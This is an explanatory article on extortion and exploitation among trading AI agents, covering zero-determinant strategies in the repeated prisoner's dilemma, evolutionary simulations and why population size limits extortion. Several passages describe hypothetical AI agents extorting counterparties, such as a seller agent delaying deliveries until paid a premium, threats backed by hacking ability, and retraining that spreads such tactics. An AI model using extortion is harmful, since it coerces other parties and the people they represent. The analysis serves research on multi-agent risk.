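# Extortion and exploitation among large populations of interacting AI agents

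## What extortion and exploitation mean between trading agents

Extortion means getting a counterparty, the other agent in a trade, to give something up by threatening harm one would not otherwise do if it refuses. Exploitation is broader. It means taking a lopsided share from a counterparty that keeps cooperating, with or without a threat. Game theorists and evolutionary biologists study both in mathematical models of repeated exchange. The same questions now apply to AI agents, programs that pursue a goal with little supervision and that companies have begun to use for trading and negotiating. Such an agent may deal with thousands of others, many of them repeatedly, and a threat that would benefit it if there were only one counterparty may not benefit it in a large population.

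In a hypothetical example, a purchasing agent buys parts for a manufacturer from 300 seller agents every day. One seller asks for $50 on top of the agreed price. Its next delivery arrives on time if the purchaser pays and late if it refuses. Each late delivery costs the manufacturer $80 in idle machines and costs the seller $20 to store goods it could have shipped. On any single day, paying is $30 cheaper than refusing, so a purchaser that looks only one day ahead will pay. The seller doesn't have to mention the link between the premium and the delay, because an agent that learns from its own records can find it. Punishing every refusal without announcing a threat is called implicit extortion.

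### Where bargaining ends and extortion begins

Set out as gains and losses against an ordinary day's business, the case looks like this:

| Outcome | Purchaser | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery on time at the agreed price (the default) | 0 | 0 |
| Purchaser pays the premium | −50 | +50 |
| Purchaser refuses, seller delays | −80 | −20 |

*Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety researchers), gives formal conditions that fit this table. In a threat, surrender is the best outcome for the extorter (+50 here) and worse than the default for the victim (−50), while carrying out the threat leaves the extorter worse off than doing nothing (−20). The threat is extortion if carrying it out also leaves the victim worse off than the default, as the delay does here (−80).

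The last condition separates extortion from hard bargaining. Every offer in a negotiation carries an implied threat to walk away, but walking away only returns the other side to where it stood before the talks. In ordinary trade, each side ends up better off than under the default.

All of this depends on the default, which is hard to pin down. Without the first row of the table, the agents face a bargaining problem, since any payment up to $80 leaves both better off than a late delivery does. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats between agents work, makes the general point that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. It suggests that the default could be whatever an agent would have done if it were only maximising its own utility. By that definition, the seller is an extorter, because the delay costs it $20 and a seller concerned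 only with its own earnings would have shipped on time. A seller that is short of lorries and charges $50 for priority gives the purchaser the same choice between losing $50 and losing $80. But that delivery would have been late anyway, so the fee pays for a faster one.

Another test, which has come up in discussions among alignment researchers, is how an agent fares when others can predict its response. It ends up worse off if they expect it to pay extortioners, but better off if they expect it to pay trading partners. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, this is because giving in encourages others to make threats, while a successful bargain encourages others to trade. In a market with 300 sellers, the purchaser that saved $30 by paying one of them faces a bill of $15,000 a day once the other 299 have learned to ask, whereas a reputation for paying invoices promptly brings it more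 sellers and probably better terms.

The test still requires comparing a world in which others expect payment with one in which they don't. That comparison is hard to make in some cases, three of which come up often in trade.

**Refusing to sell.** A seller that withholds its parts unless the price goes up is bargaining hard, however steep the price, because at worst the purchaser is left without a deal. The case is less clear if the purchaser has bought from this seller for two years and designed a product around the part. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, most recent accounts of coercion follow Robert Nozick's 1969 essay in judging a threat by how it changes the target's situation against some baseline. Nozick used the normal course of events, and on that baseline a seller that cuts off a regular customer is making a threat. *Coercion*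 (2026), an ethics handout, gives a version of Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices makes customers worse off than they were, yet is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt's alternative, the "subtraction baseline", is the situation the target would be in without the proposer's contribution. Without this seller there would be no part, so refusing to sell is still bargaining. That seems right for most markets, except where the seller already owes the delivery under a contract.

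A purchasing agent demands a ten per cent discount and threatens to post a damning review if the seller refuses. If the review would be false, this is extortion on every test above. If the goods really were poor and the agent reviews all its purchases anyway, the review is no extra harm, and the seller is paying for silence at the expense of other buyers, who lose useful information. If the review would be true but the agent would write it only to punish the refusal, the threat is extortion by the definition used here, since the agent would not otherwise have done the harm. The reputation test gives the same result, because a seller that pays for silence will hear from more dissatisfied customers. A review that follows bad service with no demand attached counts as retaliation. *Factors of extortion scenarios* treats retaliation as more acceptable than extortion because the possibility of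 it keeps agents cooperating, which benefits most of them.

Suppose a deal would create $100 of value and one agent always makes the other a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $10. The counterparty is no worse off than before if it refuses, so this isn't extortion. If it accepts day after day, it is being exploited. The result of the reputation test depends on the comparison. An agent that others expect to accept $10 does better than one that never trades, but worse than one that others expect to hold out for $40. Sellers may therefore turn down a low but positive offer today to get better ones later. The test distinguishes extortion from trade reasonably well, but it doesn't determine what share of a trade is fair.

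### A game to measure them in

To find out whether such conduct lasts, theorists strip the trade down to the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment to cooperate or to defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, and yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Much of the work on extortion uses a special case, the donation game, in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, with b larger than c. With b = 3 and c = 1 the payoffs are these, the row player's first:

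| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In a market, cooperating might mean shipping on time or paying in full. A player's payoff is always 1 higher if it defects (3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector). But if both players defect, they earn a total of 0 instead of the 4 they would earn if both cooperated. A player's surplus is its payoff minus the payoff from mutual defection, which is 0 here, so its surplus equals its payoff.

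One round leaves no room for punishing or rewarding anybody. A fixed number of rounds does not help much in theory, because nobody can retaliate after the last one, so both players defect there, and then in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, avoid the problem by letting the game run for ever and comparing average payoffs per round. Their players use strategies that remember one round. Such a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each way the previous round can have gone, plus a first move that stops mattering in the long run. Four well-known examples use only ones and zeros:

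| Strategy | Both cooperated | It cooperated, other defected | It defected, other cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unconditional defector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its own last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one, so it can exploit an unconditional cooperator without making any threat. If it defects once by accident, it earns 3 instead of 2, so it keeps defecting, and the cooperator loses 1 every round for the rest of the game.

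Extortion is harder to identify in the donation game, because the game has no move for doing damage. The worst a player can do is defect, and a target that defects in return never gets less than 0, which is what it would get without any interaction. The strategies that theorists call extortionate are a type of zero-determinant strategy, a rule that fixes a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs whatever the other player does. They withhold cooperation so that the target can raise its own surplus only by raising the extortioner's by more. Compared with no trade at all, this is hard bargaining that ends in exploitation, but compared with a relationship in which both sides had been cooperating, it looks more like the case of the seller with the late deliveries. Results about these strategies apply most directly to lopsided splits, and less directly to sabotage or blackmail,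 where refusing can leave the target well below zero.

### What copying means for software

A strategy lasts in a population only if players keep adopting it. In the model of Hilbe and colleagues, M players play one another, and at each step one randomly chosen player adopts a role model's strategy with a probability that rises with the role model's payoff. Occasionally a player switches to a random strategy instead. This process is selection without genes, because strategies with higher payoffs are copied more often.

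Successful behaviour can spread among software agents in several ways. Users switch from agents that get them poor terms to agents that get better ones. Developers reuse a prompt (the written instructions that steer a language model) when the agents running on it have done well, or retrain a model on its successful runs. Retraining can spread extortion without anyone intending it. If the most profitable negotiations in the training set are the ones where the agent delayed deliveries after a refusal, the next version will probably delay more deliveries. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes the choices of developers, consumers and regulators as forces that determine which AI models get used, copied or banned, much as natural selection determines which organisms reproduce. The report also borrows a quantity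 from evolutionary theory, the intensity of selection, which for AI agents covers how quickly they adopt the successful behaviour of their peers, how quickly users adopt and discard them, and how quickly developers replace them.

The model differs from real markets in some respects. Players in the model change one at a time, while a developer can update thousands of agents overnight. Hammond and colleagues also expect many agents to run on a small number of similar underlying models. This makes it unclear what value to use for M, because a market of a million agents steered by five prompts may behave like a large population in some respects and a very small one in others. Copying another player's strategy also differs from leaving a trading partner. A purchaser that abandons the late-delivering seller changes who trades with whom, but no agent has to change its strategy.

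### Does extortion succeed?

The published answers appear to conflict. *Game Theory*, a chapter page on the website for Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), includes a question about why AI agents might use extortion. The model answer starts with the claim that extortion strategies are "often successful" in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the repeated version of the game. It then lists features of AI that could help an extorter, such as superhuman planning and goals that stay the same over a long life. The textbook itself defines a successful act of extortion as deliberately creating a state in which extorter and target both prefer the outcome that the extorter demands. The late-delivering seller meets that definition the first time the purchaser pays.

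Evolutionary theorists reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Hilbe and colleagues found that extortioners survive in very small populations, while in reasonably large ones they can help cooperation get started but do not last. This is because a successful strategy spreads and so meets copies of itself more often, and when two extortioners meet, neither earns a surplus. *Evolution of extortion in structured populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) summarizes earlier work as showing that extortion can dominate any single opponent, but that once players can adopt whatever performs better, it becomes widespread and therefore unstable.

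The conflict comes partly from two senses of "successful". An extortioner that beats its opponent in a match is successful in the textbook's sense, but it may still vanish from a population whose members are free to copy anyone with a higher payoff. The two claims could both be true. The second sense matters more to anyone worried about a market full of agents, and in that sense the evolutionary results don't fully support the textbook's sentence. However, those results hold for a single population whose members all play one another. Hilbe and colleagues expect extortion to do much better between two separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, and the case of the purchasing agent and its 300 sellers looks more like that.

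Hammond and colleagues list coercion and extortion among the forms that conflict between AI agents could take. They argue that making each agent safe on its own would not solve the problem, because agents that faithfully serve different people still have opposed interests wherever those people do. Extortion might also become easier. An AI system that is good at breaking into other systems could threaten to cut off a rival agent's resources, and if defences do not keep up, such threats could become more common and harder to detect. The ability to make credible commitments, which agents need for many honest deals, would also make threats more believable. Because software copies easily and adapts far faster than anything biological, traits that selection favours among such agents could spread quickly. Hammond and colleagues noted in their February 2025 report that AI systems did not yet interact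 in large numbers in settings that mix shared and opposed interests.

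## How one player can force an unequal split in a repeated game

The idea that an extortioner can beat any single opponent comes from a theorem about the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, which William Press and Freeman Dyson published in 2012. A player using one of their zero-determinant strategies can, for example, ensure that its surplus is always three times its opponent's. The opponent still influences how much there is to divide, but it can't change the ratio.

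### Four probabilities and a straight line

Whether a one-round strategy, with its four probabilities of cooperating, is zero-determinant depends on how far each outcome of the last round moves the player from what it has just done. If it cooperated and will now cooperate with probability 0.6, its probability of cooperating has changed by −0.4. If it defected and will now cooperate with probability 0.6, the change is +0.6. The strategy is zero-determinant if there are three fixed numbers α, β and γ such that, after each of the four outcomes,

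change = α × own payoff + β × other's payoff + γ.

Press and Dyson proved that the long-run averages then satisfy

α × own average + β × other's average + γ = 0

whatever the other player does.

Take the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and an extortion factor χ of 3. Hilbe and colleagues give a formula for the simplest kind of extortioner, which reacts only to the other player's last move. It never cooperates after a defection, and it cooperates after a cooperation with probability (b + χc)/(c + χb), which is 6/10 here. With α = 0.1, β = −0.3 and γ = 0, the condition holds in all four cases:

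| Last round | Payoffs (extortioner, other) | Extortioner's probability of cooperating, last round → next | Change | 0.1 × own payoff − 0.3 × other's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2, 2 | 1 → 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1, 3 | 1 → 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Only the other cooperated | 3, −1 | 0 → 0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Both defected | 0, 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 |

So 0.1 times the extortioner's average payoff equals 0.3 times the other's, and the extortioner earns three times as much.

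### The proof

Press and Dyson proved the theorem with determinants (numbers computed from a matrix), so the strategies are called "zero-determinant". Hilbe and colleagues give a shorter proof that needs only addition and averages.

Let s(n) be the probability, judged from the start of the game, that the extortioner cooperates in round n. The last two columns of the table agree in every row, so averaging over the possible outcomes of round n shows that the change from s(n) to s(n+1) equals 0.1 times the extortioner's expected payoff in that round minus 0.3 times the other player's. When we add up these changes over N rounds, the intermediate terms cancel and leave s(N) − s(0). This total is always between −1 and 1 because s(N) and s(0) are both probabilities, so the average change per round approaches zero as N grows. In the long run, then, 0.1 times the extortioner's average payoff minus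 0.3 times the other player's is zero.

The proof doesn't depend on the counterparty's strategy, which may be random, clever, or based on every past round. The ratio also settles quickly, and after 1,000 rounds the extortioner's expected average is within 0.01 of three times the counterparty's.

### Why the counterparty pays

If the counterparty cooperates in every round, the extortioner cooperates in 60 per cent of them. The extortioner then earns 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 per round, while the counterparty earns 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8.

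Full cooperation is the counterparty's best reply. Each time it cooperates, it loses 1 and gets back an average of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 in the next round, a net gain of 0.8. Each time it defects, it avoids losing the 1 but forgoes the 1.8. Its average payoff per round is therefore 0.8 times the share of rounds in which it cooperates. A counterparty that adjusts its behaviour to raise its own payoff will tend to reach full cooperation without an explicit threat, which makes the strategy a form of implicit extortion.

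Two unconditional cooperators would earn 2 each. Under extortion, the extortioner earns 0.4 more than that and the counterparty earns 1.2 less. The difference of 0.8 is lost because the extortioner defects in 40 per cent of rounds. A higher extortion factor adds little. With a factor of 10, the extortioner would earn 2.58 against a full cooperator, and even an unlimited factor would raise this only to 2.67. At that point the counterparty would earn nothing and have no reason to cooperate.

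When two such extortioners meet, each one's surplus must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. If one player cooperates, the other reciprocates with probability 0.6, the first then reciprocates with the same probability, and so on until one of them fails to. Once both defect in the same round, neither cooperates again.

### Equalizing and generous strategies

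The theorem also allows equalizing strategies, which set α to zero. This removes the player's own payoff from the equation and makes the counterparty's average payoff a constant, so the counterparty has no financial reason to prefer one action over another. *Zero-determinant strategies in repeated continuously-relaxed games* (Ueda and Fujita, 2025) confirms that the player can choose any constant from the payoff of mutual defection up to that of mutual cooperation, which is 0 to 2 in the example.

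A generous strategy measures both payoffs from full cooperation instead of mutual defection. If cooperation fails, the generous player's shortfall is χ times the counterparty's. Hilbe and colleagues credit Stewart and Plotkin with drawing attention to these strategies, which do much better than extortion once strategies spread by copying. In the example game, the three kinds look like this:

| Strategy | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Payoffs against a full cooperator (own, other) | Payoffs against a full defector (own, other) |
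|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate, χ = 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 2.4, 0.8 | 0, 0 |
| Equalizing, other's payoff set to 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2.33, 1 | −0.33, 1 |
| Generous, χ = 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 2, 2 | −0.4, 1.2 |

A counterparty that switches from full defection to full cooperation gains 0.8 per round against either the extortionate or the generous strategy. Both strategies therefore give it the same incentive to cooperate, and extortion only adds a larger share for the extortioner. The extortioner also never earns less than its counterparty, whereas a defector can take advantage of the generous player.

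### Refusal

The theorem fixes the ratio of the two players' surpluses but not their size. If the counterparty refuses to cooperate, both surpluses fall to zero, so the extortioner loses 2.4 per round and the counterparty loses 0.8.

That gives the counterparty some leverage. Suppose it refuses to cooperate until the extortioner switches to tit-for-tat, after which both cooperate and earn 2 per round. If it refuses for thirty rounds, it gives up 24, which it recovers in twenty rounds at the better rate. The extortioner should prefer 2 to the nothing it earns during the refusal. But if the extortioner is a fixed program that nobody will revise, the refusal is wasted. Ueda, Yagi and Ichinose (2025) make a related distinction in *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game*, noting that extortion forces full cooperation from a learning player "without a theory of mind". Such a player treats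 the extortioner's strategy as fixed and adjusts its own play to earn more. A player that thinks the extortioner might also change has a reason to hold out. People may refuse simply because they resent the split, which is a question for laboratory experiments.

### Games that end

*Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (Ichinose and Masuda, 2018) covers games in which another round follows with a fixed probability w. In these games, the extortioner has to open with a defection and must never cooperate after a mutual defection. In the example, it also has to return a cooperative move with probability 0.6/w instead of 0.6, to make up for games that end before it can respond. If w is 0.8, which means five rounds on average, that probability is 0.75.

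At w = 0.6, or two and a half rounds on average, an extortioner with a factor of 3 must return every favour. At lower values of w, a factor of 3 is impossible, because even returning every favour would leave the counterparty with less than a third of the extortioner's surplus. Higher factors remain possible in shorter games, so shortening the game rules out mild extortion before it rules out more severe extortion. All three classes of strategy become impossible once w falls below c/b, which is one third here.

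Firms that trade every day can easily meet these thresholds. The same mathematics covers impatience if w is how much a player values next round's payoff relative to this round's. But if both sides know in advance which round is the last, extortion fails for the same reason cooperation does.

Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, work out exactly which relations a player can enforce when future payoffs count for less than present ones. In the example, their condition concerns the imbalance, meaning the extortioner's payoff minus three times the counterparty's, which the extortioner wants to average zero. The counterparty's choice between cooperating and defecting shifts the imbalance by 6, and the extortioner's own choice shifts it by 10. The extortioner can correct the counterparty's shift only in the next round, so 10w must be at least 6, which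 gives the same threshold of 0.6.

They also prove that a longer memory adds nothing. Any relation that some strategy can enforce, however complicated the strategy, a player can also enforce by mixing two fixed ways of acting and carrying forward information from a single round. A standard optimisation method, linear programming, finds such strategies efficiently. For AI agents this cuts both ways. An agent with perfect records of every past trade has no more of this kind of power than a very simple one, but the simple one already has all of it. (A better memory may still help an agent to work out whom it is dealing with, which is a different skill from binding every possible opponent to the same ratio.)

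### Mistakes and hidden costs

Suppose the extortioner misreads 5 per cent of its counterparty's moves, sometimes taking a punctual delivery for a late one or vice versa. It now cooperates with probability 0.57 after a real cooperation and 0.03 after a real defection. Hilbe and colleagues show that in the donation game every strategy that reacts only to the other's last move is zero-determinant, so a linear relation between the players' payoffs still holds, but not the intended one. A full cooperator now earns 0.71 and the extortioner 2.43. Against a full defector, the extortioner earns −0.03 and the defector 0.09, so the extortioner is no longer guaranteed to earn at least as much as the other side. Two extortioners who both make such mistakes earn about 0.13 each, slightly more than before, because misreadings occasionally lead them to cooperate.

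*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024) points out that the definition of extortion requires a precise algebraic relation between a player's probabilities of cooperating. An extortioner that makes mistakes can't quite meet this definition, because any player who rewards cooperation will occasionally reward a defection by accident. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the strategy no longer fits the definition exactly, but this makes little difference to the victim.

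A payoff that the extortioner can't see is a more serious obstacle. *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency* (Liu, Wang and Wu, 2026) supposes that a player privately favours either cooperation or defection and gets a lower payoff whenever it acts against that view. The other player sees the action but not the view behind it. The paper proves that no player can then enforce an exact linear relation. Under certain conditions, a player can still enforce an inequality, such as earning more than its counterparty or keeping the counterparty's earnings below some ceiling.

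In ordinary trade, each side's costs are probably usually hidden from the other. The seller that delays deliveries until it gets its $50 premium may not know whether a delay costs the manufacturer $80 or only $40. If it costs $40, the manufacturer loses less by accepting the delay than by paying the premium, and the scheme fails. The seller could learn the cost by trying different prices, but that takes time and works only if the manufacturer's responses reveal its costs.

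### Firms that choose quantities

Most trades offer more choices than cooperating or defecting. In Cournot's model of an oligopoly, a few firms make the same product, each decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Ueda and colleagues looked for strategies in this game that control payoffs by switching between two quantities. They found none that hold the rivals' profit at a fixed level and none that extort.

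The paper's numerical example helps explain why an extortioner can't always enforce its ratio in the Cournot game. A unit costs 1 to make, and each firm can make at most 2.5 units. A rival that produces the maximum drives the price to zero and loses 2.5. To maintain a factor of 3, the extortioner would have to lose about three times as much, but it can also lose at most 2.5. A longer memory wouldn't help, because the ratio fails even against a rival that simply produces the maximum in every round. The donation game doesn't have this problem, because a player that refuses to cooperate leaves both players with zero, where the ratio still holds.

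Hardly any firm would do this. If two firms can choose only between the ordinary competitive quantity and the smaller one a cartel would pick, the game is again a prisoner's dilemma and extortion is possible. So the result rules out a strategy that is guaranteed to extort every conceivable rival, but it doesn't rule out extorting a sensible one.

Ueda and colleagues found a strategy that guarantees a firm exactly the average profit of its rivals. They simulated it against rivals that kept making small changes to their own strategies and kept the ones that raised their profits. When there was only one rival, it ended up producing the cartel quantity in every round. Ueda and colleagues count this as promoting collusion, but it seems a bad deal for the controlling firm, because each firm earned about 0.054 per round, compared with 0.111 under their formula for ordinary competition. The controlling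 firm produced 0.5 units in most rounds and its rival produced 0.25. Together that is more than the 0.67 units that two competing firms would produce, so buyers usually paid slightly less than they would have under competition.

The strategy failed to control two learning rivals. In most rounds both chose the competitive quantity, and they settled at a profit of about 0.040 each, although each would have earned 0.050 if both had kept to the cartel quantity. The strategy ties the firm's profit to its rivals' average, so one rival can still gain at the other's expense. Ueda and colleagues leave open whether other learning methods would give the same result. If the result holds more widely, steering a large group with one strategy would be difficult, because each rival has less influence on the average as the group grows.

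Buyers and sellers also differ in what they put into a deal. Dimou and McAvoy examine a donation game in which the two players give up different amounts when they cooperate. A player can sometimes force equal payoffs, but can't force payoffs proportional to what each player gives up.

Ueda and Fujita model each player as a population whose opponents observe what share of its members cooperates. They prove that every form of control available in the original game remains available, and that new forms become possible in some games. A company that runs thousands of copies of one agent might fit this description, and could therefore gain more control over its counterparties. The game is still between two sides, though, even when each side is a population.

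### From one pair to a market

An agent's income in a market is the sum of its payoffs from many matches, so outscoring each opponent does not guarantee a high total. Suppose 99 tit-for-tat agents and one extortioner with a factor of 3 all play one another in endless games. Tit-for-tat keeps the two payoffs in a match equal, while the extortioner keeps its own payoff at three times its opponent's, so both earn zero when they meet. The extortioner never earns less than its opponent, but it averages zero while the tit-for-tat agents average 1.98. Among 99 unconditional cooperators, the same extortioner would average 2.4 and the cooperators 1.99.

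The theorem holds in both markets and does not predict which one an agent will face. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well across diverse conditions. They warn that most published results rest on a small and somewhat arbitrary choice of opponents. In a real market, the mix of strategies also changes as agents copy whatever earns more.

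The theorem also assumes that neither player can leave the game. A purchaser with 300 sellers to choose from can move its orders elsewhere after a second late delivery, and the first seller can then no longer enforce a ratio. Among deployed agents, the result fits best where leaving is hard, as when a manufacturer has designed its product around a part that only one supplier makes.

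## Extortion in a single evolving population, and why size matters

Extortioners earn nothing from each other, so each one earns less as more agents copy the strategy. How badly this hurts them depends on population size.

### The threshold

Suppose everyone in a population of M agents plays everyone else, and all but one are extortioners with the same factor χ. The exception is a newcomer that cooperates at least some of the time and earns s per round against an extortioner. The newcomer plays only extortioners, so its average is s. Each extortioner earns χs from the newcomer and nothing from the other M−2 agents, so its average is χs/(M−1). The extortioners therefore earn less than the newcomer if M is greater than 1+χ.

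With an extortion factor of 3, the threshold is a population of four. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a newcomer that always cooperates earns 0.8 from each extortioner, and each extortioner earns 2.4 from it. In a population of three, the extortioners average 1.2, more than the newcomer. In a population of four, everyone averages 0.8. The extortioners' average falls to 0.6 in a population of five and about 0.02 in a population of 100. In populations larger than four, the newcomer still earns only a third as much as its opponent in each match, but it has the highest average, so an agent that copies the highest earner would copy the newcomer.

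The argument holds only if s is positive. A lone defector or tit-for-tat agent earns nothing from extortioners, so it ties with them at zero however large the population is.

*Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013, the published version of their 2012 paper) gives an example with a very harsh extortioner, whose factor is 100. It earns 1.13 per round against a win-stay, lose-shift player, who earns 0.01. Two win-stay, lose-shift players earn 2 each when they play each other. In an infinite population where 40 per cent play win-stay, lose-shift and the rest extort, win-stay, lose-shift averages 0.81 and extortion 0.45. In a population of five with the same proportions, extortion does better, averaging 0.57 against 0.51. Because no agent plays itself, each win-stay, lose-shift agent has only one opponent of its own kind among its four, while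 each extortioner has two agents to exploit.

Harsher extortion can therefore survive in larger populations. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, a mathematical study of every strategy that enforces a linear relation between payoffs, likewise finds that extortioners in a finite population are stable only if they demand enough. By the formula above, extortioners in a population of 300 would need a factor of more than 299. A counterparty that always cooperated would then earn less than 0.01 per round, and the extortioners would hardly earn more, since nearly all their matches would be with each other.

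### Extortioners among cooperators

The threshold applies when almost everyone is an extortioner. Whether a few extortioners can survive in a large population depends on who else is in it. Hilbe and colleagues give formulas for what five common strategies earn against one another in the long run. With b = 3, c = 1 and χ = 3, the strategy on the left earns the following per round:

| | vs extortioner | vs unconditional cooperator | vs unconditional defector | vs tit-for-tat | vs win-stay, lose-shift |
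|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 0.8 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 0.31 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The figures match what these strategies earn if players make rare mistakes. After a mistake, two tit-for-tat agents can spend many rounds retaliating against each other, so they average 1 instead of 2. Win-stay, lose-shift agents return to cooperation after a mistake when they play each other, but not when they play an unconditional cooperator.

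Suppose an unlimited population contains only extortioners and unconditional cooperators, and a share x of the agents extort. An extortioner averages 2.4(1−x) and a cooperator averages 2(1−x) + 0.8x. These averages are equal when x is one third, and everyone then earns 1.6. Extortioners earn more and spread when x is below one third, while cooperators earn more when x is above it. The share of extortioners therefore returns to one third after a small disturbance, and no increase in population size will remove them.

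A higher extortion factor χ lowers everyone's payoff. The ratio of extortioners to cooperators is c(χ−1) to b+c, so at χ = 9 there are two extortioners for every cooperator, and the average payoff drops to 0.86.

Getting rid of extortion therefore takes a better strategy, such as win-stay, lose-shift, as well as a large population. A single agent that brings this strategy into the one-third mixture earns 2.5 from two thirds of its opponents and 0.31 from the other third, an average of 1.77 against everyone else's 1.6. It also earns more than an extortioner does against cooperators, extortioners and other win-stay, lose-shift agents, so extortioners keep losing ground as the mix changes. After they are gone, win-stay, lose-shift displaces the cooperators as well.

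Agents that always cooperate do better against an extortioner, earning 0.8 per round, than against win-stay, lose-shift, where they earn only 0.5.

Unconditional defectors also destabilize the mixture, because a newcomer that always defects earns 2 on average. They drive out the cooperators, which leaves the extortioners with nobody to extort, and everyone then earns nothing.

Hilbe and colleagues write that tit-for-tat can also invade the mixture, but their payoffs contradict this. A tit-for-tat newcomer earns 2 from the cooperators and nothing from the extortioners, an average of 1.33, well short of 1.6. By the same formulas, it falls short for every extortion factor above 1. Tit-for-tat does not give in to extortioners, but while they have plenty of cooperators to exploit, this lowers the newcomer's payoff more than theirs.

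### How extortion can help cooperation start

Tit-for-tat can spread once defectors have taken over, because in a population of defectors and extortioners, two tit-for-tat agents earn 1 from each other while everyone else earns nothing. Win-stay, lose-shift spreads less easily because it loses 0.5 per round to a defector. In a population of only defectors and win-stay, lose-shift agents, it does better than defection only if more than half the agents already use it.

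Extortioners can help win-stay, lose-shift invade a population of defectors. An extortioner among defectors earns zero, as the defectors do, so selection doesn't act against it and the number of extortioners can grow by chance. A win-stay, lose-shift newcomer earns 0.31 from each extortioner and loses 0.5 to each defector, so its average payoff is above zero once extortioners make up about 62 per cent of the population. It can then take over, and the population moves from defection to cooperation as the extortioners disappear.

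Hilbe and colleagues simulated this in their copying model with a factor of 2. When the only strategies were defection and win-stay, lose-shift, defectors dominated at every population size. Adding either extortion or tit-for-tat made win-stay, lose-shift the most common strategy in large populations. Tit-for-tat helped slightly more than extortion, and extortioners were never the most common type.

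*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* tests whether extortion helps cooperation evolve by excluding all strategies close to extortion from its simulations. Without them, average payoffs fell at every population size tested, and in large populations cooperation hardly ever got started. The main model leaves out win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that might have offered another route to cooperation. Cooperation can also collapse in this model. Very forgiving cooperators spread by chance in a cooperative population, defectors take advantage of them, and the cycle begins again, so populations pass through extortion repeatedly.

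### Ten players or twenty

Adding a sixth strategy might have changed the result, so Hilbe and colleagues ran a second set of simulations in which a newcomer could have any combination of the four probabilities that define a one-round strategy. Everyone in the population began with the same strategy. Random newcomers then appeared one at a time, ten million in all, and each newcomer's strategy either spread to everybody or died out before the next one appeared. The researchers counted selection as favouring extortion if the population spent more time close to an extortionate strategy than it would have if payoffs made no difference.

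With b = 3 and c = 1, selection favoured extortion only in populations of up to about ten. With the payoffs Press and Dyson used (5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector), the limit was about twenty. These limits are less exact than 1+χ, because the simulated newcomers could be extortioners with any factor, or not extortioners at all. But the pattern is the same, and it held when the researchers changed the benefit of cooperation, the strength of selection and the rule for copying.

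In populations of more than twenty, agents played something close to win-stay, lose-shift over 98 per cent of the time, and average payoffs approached those of full cooperation. This depends on cooperation being valuable enough, because win-stay, lose-shift is stable against other strategies only if b is more than twice c. When b is smaller relative to c, win-stay, lose-shift can lose out to defectors, but extortioners still don't gain a lasting place. Among the five strategies in the table, no mixture that includes extortioners is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody can gain by switching.

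Adami and Hintze (2013), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, reached a similar conclusion with a much larger population. They simulated 1,024 agents, each playing eight randomly chosen opponents for an average of about 500 moves, with the same payoffs as Press and Dyson. They tested an equalizer, which holds every opponent to 2 points per round, against win-stay, lose-shift. The equalizer won direct matches by about 2.45 to 2, but win-stay, lose-shift agents earned 3 each when they played one another, compared with 2 each for equalizers. In the average of 40 runs, win-stay, lose-shift took over whether equalizers started as 40 or 60 per cent of the population.

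They did not simulate extortioners in this way. Their case against extortion rests on payoffs. Two extortioners earn 1 per round from each other, the payoff for mutual defection, and any opponent that cooperates with them earns more. By their formula, an unconditional cooperator earns 1.91 against an extortioner with a factor of 3. In a very large population, where nearly every opponent is an extortioner, the cooperator therefore earns more than the extortioners do. This repeats the reasoning behind 1+χ, so it should count as support for that argument and not as a separate experiment on extortion.

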